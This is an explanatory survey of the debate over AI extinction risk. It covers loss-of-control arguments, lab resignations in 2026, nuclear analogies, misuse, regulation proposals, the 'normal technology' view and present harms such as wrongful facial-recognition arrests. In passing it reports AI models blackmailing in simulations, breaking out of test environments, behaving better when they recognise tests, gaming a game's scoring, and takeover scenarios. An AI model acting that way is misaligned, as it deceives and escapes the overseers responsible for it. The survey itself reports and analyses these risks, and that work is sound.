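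For AI to threaten human survival, its resistance to people would also have to succeed. Bengio told the senators that "intelligence gives power". Critics often object that this kind of argument treats intelligence as unlimited power. They say that the cleverest people seldom rule countries, and that thinking cannot replace the experiments, factories and soldiers needed to overpower a society.

The argument does not require an AI system with unlimited power, only one that can defeat the people trying to stop it. Amodei's imagined system has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Superior technology does not explain that victory by itself, because Hernán Cortés also had many thousands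 of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic. Still, people fear that an AI system with money and a talent for persuasion could win in roughly the same way, by recruiting others. The objection is strongest on speed, because building things and running experiments take time however clever the planner is, and people might use that time to notice and respond.

The usual explanation of how losing control of an AI system could lead to human extinction is that the system, pursuing its own ends, might take the land, energy and materials that people need, or kill people because they could interfere. It might also leave them alive but powerless, which Bostrom would still call an existential catastrophe. Legislators seldom hear this explanation in full, and Bourgon's opening statement mentioned it only briefly.

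### The race, and the warnings of September 2026

Much of the evidence that competition pushes AI developers forward comes from the developers themselves. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan reports Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

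Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would eventually have to cut corners.

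Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Marks, more senior employees tend to be more worried, and companies continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. Marks wrote that the companies' plan, insofar as they have one, is to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align today's systems. That would leave the hardest part of the problem to systems whose aims nobody can yet verify.

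Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Not all the critics were insiders. In November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement on the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

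Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar warning. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reaction to an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against Coxon's warning. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks some of the most extreme views of AI risk reached the public partly because "fear sells".

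The September statements are good evidence that people close to the work sincerely fear extinction and lack a proven way to prevent it. They are weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because they relied mostly on incidents and trends that were already public.

There is also room for doubt about whether the race has to continue. Coxon described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which suggests that some of the pressure comes from mistaken beliefs about rivals. Hinton told the Senate committee that governments will only pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks, which they carry out against each other, but that none of them wants AI to take over. He compared this to the shared American and Soviet interest in avoiding nuclear war. But a shared interest may not be enough. It did not lead to control of the atomic bomb in 1946, when neither side would take the first risk.

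### Why AI might be worse than the bomb

In March 2023, Bengio said that AI was potentially "as destructive as nuclear bombs" (Patriquin, 2023, *AI potentially 'as destructive as nuclear bombs,' Mila founder says*). Others think it could be worse, for reasons mostly unrelated to explosive force.

An AI agent chooses its own steps and could do harm that nobody decided on, whereas a warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it. A trained AI model is also easier to reproduce, because it is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, while each new warhead takes more uranium or plutonium and a factory to work it. Unlike a bomb, AI could also design better weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which would include weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

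Deterrence might also fail against an AI system beyond human control. Gunitsky points out that such a system has no cities to lose. The threat of destruction might not deter it either, and destroying one copy would leave the others running. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can still deter each other from building dangerous AI, but this would influence only the governments, and it would have to work before the system escaped human control.

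Hinton adds that AI is harder to give up. He told the senators that countries could conceivably have decided against the hydrogen bomb because "it's only good for blowing things up", whereas AI will be valuable in medicine, education and almost every industry.

In other ways nuclear weapons are clearly more dangerous. Thousands of warheads exist today and could destroy much of the world within hours of an order, while people who call AI the greater danger are talking about systems that companies are still trying to build. Large AI models also depend on data centres, electricity and specialised chips, all of which people supply and can cut off, and an escaped copy would need hardware able to run it.

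One of the Canadian MPs who doubted that AI was so different from earlier inventions recalled that scientists had once expected people to die in cars travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. Bourgon agreed that many such alarms had been wrong, but said "it turned out that nuclear weapons were real". The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 left no doubt about that. No comparable event has shown that AI can escape human control and kill on a large scale, and many people see this as a reason to doubt the whole argument.

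People made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, but if an AI system took permanent control there would be no second attempt. "We don't have that feedback loop," Bourgon told the Buckley Beacon. The case for AI risk therefore has to use smaller failures as evidence, which is why its supporters pay so much attention to blackmail in a simulation or a break-out from a test.

Critics who demand a demonstration like Hiroshima that AI could end humanity are also asking for more than Hiroshima proved, which was that one bomb could destroy a city. Even so, the bombing proved that the weapon worked, and nobody has comparable proof that an AI system could defeat people determined to stop it.

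### Misuse by people

AI that does exactly what it is told could also contribute to a catastrophe if the wrong person gives the instructions. The most common fear is of a new disease. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed. Its 2026 edition finds that AI's growing scientific ability has heightened the threat of new biological weapons, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Hinton told the senators that people using AI to create dangerous viruses was already an urgent problem.

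Companies train their models to refuse such requests. Hinton considers this training fairly easy to defeat, especially when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. Bourgon told MPs that a general model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help someone else find a poison, so rules written for one industry will not fit it.

Using AI to start a pandemic requires neither superintelligence nor a system with its own aims, which makes this danger easier to believe than the argument about loss of control. But an attacker would still have to grow a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it, and even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors. On present evidence, misuse is therefore mainly a global catastrophic risk rather than a threat to human survival.

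Preventing the misuse of AI resembles the nuclear problem because both require keeping dangerous technology away from people who would use it to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips as governments track uranium. Bengio worries about misuse by states and companies as well as terrorists. He told the Senate committee that even if researchers learn to make AI perfectly reliable, whoever controls the most powerful systems could use them to secure their own power.

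### Halt, slow or regulate

People who share this fear disagree about what to do. Bourgon would stop the race to build AI that exceeds humans in every way, but keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI for drug discovery. A country that stopped alone would achieve little, so MIRI proposes that governments first build what it calls an off-switch. This would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict the most advanced development, and to check that others are doing the same, if they later decide to. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, welcomed Canadian lawmakers' support for an international prohibition on superintelligence in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

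Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified beside Bourgon, said he could not define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on something that nobody could define. Bourgon had offered a definition, but a regulator would need to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it. This is one reason proposals for a halt focus on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count.

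A halt might mean giving up less than people expect. Newport does not believe in the extinction scenario at all, but argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, would survive because they have little to do with the giant language models that OpenAI and Anthropic build.

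ControlAI quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, calling for rules that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He adds that developers cannot currently comply because they "do not understand what they are building". If a government adopted such rules, the most advanced work would stop until developers could show that it was safe.

Many employees of AI companies want to slow development. Marks says that staff "desperately" want time to work out how to build AI more safely, and more than 1,100 employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support ways of pacing development. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules, but also thinks developers will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. Marks has stayed at Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely, but Coxon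 left the industry and urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on.

Bengio puts more weight on who builds AI and how. He wants national laws, treaties and more openness from companies, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to design AI that is safe from the start. He suggests in the Public Policy Forum's *Yoshua Bengio 2026 Testimonial Dinner Award Honouree* that several countries develop AI together as a public good, and cites nuclear agreements as a precedent.

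Hinton does not think slowing AI is possible, because it has too many good uses. He asked the senators to require thorough testing of chatbots before release and to pay for far more research into how people could live alongside something more intelligent than themselves. If nobody finds an answer before AI overtakes people, he told the committee, "I think we're toast." He estimates that 1% of AI researchers or fewer work on that question. He suggests building into AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, though he does not know whether anyone can.

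## The view that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology

The case for extinction risk assumes that a machine more intelligent than people could gain power over them. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected that assumption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it.

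The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Kapoor and Narayanan object to treating AI as something like a separate species, whether in hope or in fear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they admit that the word "normal" misled some readers and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

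The view combines a description, a prediction and a prescription: AI is a tool now, it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and people should treat it as one. The prediction depends partly on the prescription, because people will keep control of AI only if they choose to.

### From invention to everyday use

A company can release a better AI model in a day, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that most benefits and harms come when people use it, several slow steps after its release.

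| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Shortages of chips and money, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | Knowledge that nobody has written down, and lessons that come only from real use |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Habit, learning time and distrust |
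| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it | Reorganising work, regulation, and decisions that many people must take together |

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line, given workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people.

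Progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because nobody can foresee all the ways a more complex model might fail. The health-records company Epic, for example, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly predicted sepsis from its treatment.

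AI can learn much faster in games than on roads. Within a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving produces better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing.

AI agents face a milder version of this problem. A hypothetical agent that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and never catches its own errors would finish a twenty-step task correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard.

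They also think people overestimate how fast AI has spread. A much-quoted survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, and it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. In another survey, most American doctors said they use AI, but this included software that types up their dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before.

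*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis that Kapoor and Narayanan checked in draft, sets out two good replies from people who expect faster change. First, factory owners had to rebuild their factories to suit electric motors, but a sufficiently flexible AI system might adapt itself to the workplace. Second, cautious firms may not determine how fast AI spreads if bolder rivals adopt it first and take their customers.

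### Why people might keep control

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have nearly the same brains as their ancestors before farming, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. They therefore argue that an advanced AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. They doubt that AI will far outdo such people at much beyond tasks like chess, where speed of calculation decides the result.

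Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they think a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also gains power, and that people can prevent this. Alignment researchers mostly try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rather limit what any system can do, whatever its aims.

Many of the methods Kapoor and Narayanan suggest for controlling AI are old. Security engineers give each program only the access its task requires, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Developers can also make an agent's actions reversible, monitor it for odd behaviour, and use simpler, more dependable AI to check its work. Kapoor and Narayanan don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect supervising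 AI to become a large part of people's work.

They also expect companies to want to keep AI under control for commercial reasons. Among self-driving firms, the more cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence after an aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies quickly.

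Kapoor and Narayanan consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of AI's dangers. The standard example in philosophy is an AI system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that nobody would give such a system the chance, because a robot that broke traffic laws or stole when sent out for paperclips would fail long before its owners trusted it with anything important.

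They call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could reveal whether one will happen. The distinction is useful, but it is a poor reason to give a risk low priority, since astronomers watched YR4 closely because they did not know whether it would hit. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the fast-takeover scenario *AI 2027*, specifically disputes giving speculative risks low priority. It also disputes the claim that people can control AI without aligning it.

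The argument from early failures is the most vulnerable part of the case. It holds for a system that blunders, but much less well for one that behaves better when it recognises a test. Bengio says the most advanced models can often recognise tests. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. The break-outs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in the summer of 2026 suggest that limiting a system's access is hard even for the companies that built it.

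*Lab vs. Life* reduces this view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI general and capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is people's decision to keep supervising AI, even though the temptation to stop will grow as AI improves.

### Physical, legal and economic limits

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan. In a *Journal of Cyber Policy* paper, summarised in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an "unscientific myth". The term usually means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Mueller thinks believers in AGI wrongly assume that a machine's abilities can become general without limit, that machines have desires and an instinct for survival, and that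 superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

His physical argument is that a data centre can't maintain itself. It needs people to supply electricity, replace parts and carry out the AI's decisions, and the laws of physics limit how large and fast any computer can be. His legal argument is that AI consists of many applications, most of which existing agencies or laws already cover. The Food and Drug Administration can supervise medical AI, for instance, and copyright law covers the collection of training data.

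Mueller also discusses a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game because it scored more points that way than by finishing. He blames the scoring system and says programmers can fix such faults by reprogramming the machine. His argument is persuasive for a game, where everyone can see the boat going in circles, but it depends on people noticing the fault and still being able to correct it, which those who fear loss of control doubt. Their argument also does not assume that a machine has a survival instinct. Mueller's point about electricity and spare parts is stronger, but the need for them limits an AI system only while the people who supply them refuse to cooperate with it.

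The economist Amar Bhidé reaches a similar conclusion from the history of business. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, he argues that steam engines, aircraft, computers, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all developed through a long "massively multiplayer game" that no authority could direct. Users and small firms contributed as much as inventors did. He considers the Manhattan Project an exception, in which one government paid for a single weapon and built it in secret within a few years.

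AI in 2026 fits both patterns. A few companies with enormous budgets train the strongest models, which resembles the Manhattan Project, while millions of people and firms work out how to use them. Bhidé's history is a good guide to how people and firms find those uses, but it is less helpful for understanding dangers that could arise inside the companies before anyone else has used the model.

### Why they prefer resilience to non-proliferation

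Non-proliferation for AI could mean controls on chip exports, licences to build powerful models, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread despite such limits because many organisations publish their code and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to replace.

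They argue that training models to refuse harmful requests will not stop misuse either, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A criminal who wants to steal passwords might ask one model to summarise people's public profiles and another to write a friendly email. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the criminal knows that both are part of an attack. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

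These defences are examples of resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and learned to repair it faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the companies' testing tools had long been better than any unaided human at finding flaws, and anyone, including attackers, could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who never use AI.

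Proponents of this view think limits on who may build AI could increase its risks. If a few companies supplied every model, a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows affected its users in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees could then study the models closely enough to make them safer.

This leaves governments with a dilemma. Open models help defenders and prevent monopoly if AI is an ordinary technology, but they would put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any compromise suits both futures. They recommend starting with measures that help in either, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

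They acknowledge that resilience is also hard to achieve. It needs new laws, steady funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government has a poor record of achieving. They also concede that a delay of a few months before a dangerous capability spreads can help if defenders use the time. Their history of computer security includes a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Society recovered easily enough, but recovering from an engineered pandemic would be much harder, so defences against one would have to work before the first attack.

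### Whether alarm produces bad regulation

Many people who regard AI as an ordinary technology also argue that fear of existential risk is itself harmful. James Lewis makes this case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where he directed technology research. He considers nuclear weapons the only technology ever to pose an existential risk, and thinks they led people to expect catastrophe from every later technology. He lists failed predictions, including mass famine and overpopulation, and warns that laws based on such fears would slow economic growth and hurt poorer people most.

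Some of Lewis's examples are weaker than they look. Plant breeders and governments helped prevent the predicted famines. He also mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* attributes the demand for strict global rules to the belief that AI is unprecedented. It argues that the main ideas behind AI are many decades old and that institutions can manage its risks by gradually changing rules and practices. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* likewise argues that alarm leads to bad policy. Mueller fears "sweeping and potentially authoritarian" controls over all information technology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super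 Intelligent'?*, blames utopian hype as much as panic for misdirecting lawmakers. Others object that both hype and panic distract from harms AI already causes.

The most specific complaint is about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Suppose every developer of a powerful model needs a licence that costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and all of it for one with $10 million. Large companies may therefore benefit from rules even if they complain about them. Open-weight developers have a further problem, because they can't promise to control how others use a model once its weights are published.

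Regulatory capture is a real danger, but it does not explain every safety proposal. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, which would be surprising if it had been written for their benefit. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which shows that lawmakers can exempt small firms.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better historical warning. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Officials feared that encryption would protect criminals. Courts and later governments relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The same essay also gives an example on the other side. After terrorists took up dynamite, governments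 expanded police surveillance, and the public largely accepted it.

They judge whether a restriction goes too far by asking whether it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they require.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, would rely mainly on existing law. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, Joe Biden's combative competition regulator, both said in September 2026 that prosecutors and courts already have the power to deal with dangerous AI. However, existing law works best for punishing companies after an injury, and it would be of little use if a disaster left nobody to sue.

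### The lesson of nuclear power

Critics of AI alarm often cite nuclear power as a safe and useful technology that fear made too expensive. Reactor accidents have killed far fewer people than smoke from coal. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. If public fear led regulators to demand increasingly costly precautions, and utilities burned coal instead, the precautions led to additional deaths.

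Researchers disagree about how much of the expense came from regulation. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, but the cancellations began well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation probably added to the soft costs too, since rule changes during construction cause redesign and delay.

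South Korea cut the cost of building reactors over time by repeating standard designs, according to figures Jessica Lovering and colleagues published in 2016. This suggests that strict safety rules need not ruin an industry if the rules and designs stay stable.

Kapoor and Narayanan observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that ran its reactors carelessly would mostly harm itself. They expect careless uses of AI, too, to mostly harm the country responsible. They also note that the damage from nuclear accidents provoked a backlash that many people think crippled the industry. On that reading, an AI company that wants a lasting market has good reason to accept strong safety rules early.

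### How the view has fared since April 2025

The prediction of slow economic change has held up best. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) reported in May that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

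Small occupations can suffer heavy losses that barely change national averages, as copywriters and translators already had by 2025. Spending on AI has also grown much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That growth is fast, although much of it may come from software companies, which can adopt AI with little reorganisation.

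One of Kapoor and Narayanan's two testable predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they were comparing AI with modern people who have training and tools.

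In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The prediction still holds as worded, since AI has drawn level with expert teams without clearly passing them. If chance sets the limit on accuracy, AI systems should not pull clearly ahead, so the next year or two of results will be a good test.

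The other prediction was that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in advance that donations are weak evidence of this kind of persuasion, because people often give willingly. The prediction could therefore still be right, but it covers much less than most readers would have supposed.

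Computer security is a harder case for the thesis. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or factory to reorganise, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, so slow adoption offers no protection. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target. But schools and small hospitals are not well guarded, and Kapoor and Narayanan name them among the places most at risk. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, if they have the money and staff to fix them.

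The most important test of this view is AI's role in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other achieved 2%.

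AI therefore does a large and growing share of the routine work, while people still supply most of the new ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this kind of gradual increase rather than a sudden jump, though a doubling in seven months is faster than "gradual" suggests. In May 2026 they criticised Google for claiming that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt was thousands of lines long. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

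Their position on AI that improves itself has become more cautious. The 2025 essay gave the subject little space, because they thought a better design could not overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. In a footnote to their guide that September, they said they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework in July "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as self-improvement. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research laboratory that will study the prospects of self-improvement, how fast AI spreads and what holds it back.

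## The view that policy should address harms already happening

Many researchers and campaigners who reject the framing of AI as an extinction threat still want much stricter rules, because companies and public authorities already use AI in ways that hurt people.

The best-known proponents of this view include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues warned that large language models absorb the prejudices in their training text, and that their fluency can lead readers to imagine a mind behind the words. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the four replied that its signatories were worrying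 about imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power. Bender and Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year, listing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as dangers that already exist.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes several more harms. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, cameras that scan faces in public without consent, and people using AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls.

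Other complaints concern harm to people who help build AI and to people who confide in it. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide; the company denies responsibility.

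Another worry is the concentration of money and power in a few companies. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, points out that the eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. He expects the biggest technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, with more and more of it borrowed. Scherer also thinks language models are too unreliable to replace many workers, though AI's recent results in mathematics and programming have weakened that argument. But his warning about debt applies even if AI proves as useful as investors hope, because the loans could fall due before the profits arrive.

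### One wrongful arrest, from harm to remedy

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred picture from a shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

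Williams is Black, and researchers already knew that such errors were more common for some groups than for others. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The next year, an American government laboratory found that many of the face-matching programs it tested produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

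The software's mistake would have done little damage if detectives had treated the match as a lead and checked it. The photo line-up did not test the match, since Williams was in it only because he looked like the man in the picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on his behalf, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules. Detroit's police may no longer arrest people or put them in a line-up based on a match alone. They also agreed to review past cases in which they had used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. Some campaigners want to stop the police from using the software at all.

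This remedy took more than four years, and Williams learned why the police had come for him only by luck, when a detective let slip that the computer must have got it wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know AI has affected them. No single British regulator coordinates the rules, and powerful developers can pass liability on to customers who are less able to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Someone in Williams's position could then have a claim against the software's maker as well as the police.

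### Doubting extinction and wanting more regulation

People's views on extinction don't reliably predict whether they want new laws. Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new regulations. Altman called the fears about AI justified but backed self-regulation.

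Advocates of action on present harms disagree with both men. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026), they urge lawmakers to take advice from independent experts rather than from the companies. They also disagree with Mueller and others who think existing agencies can cope, because they see the kind of gaps in existing law that the British committee described. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *Expert Comment* that ordinary people pay for AI and keep it going, so the prospect of a richer economy is not enough in return when AI's makers warn that it could be an existential danger.

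The political left is also divided over the risk of extinction. On 14 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, two left-leaning American magazines published opposite responses. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and the use of AI in war while executives grow rich. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, thought readers should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

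### Khlaaf's challenge to the nuclear comparison

In the *TIME* article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Heidy Khlaaf argues that companies compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones but resist rules like those that make nuclear power safe (Khlaaf, 2023). Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

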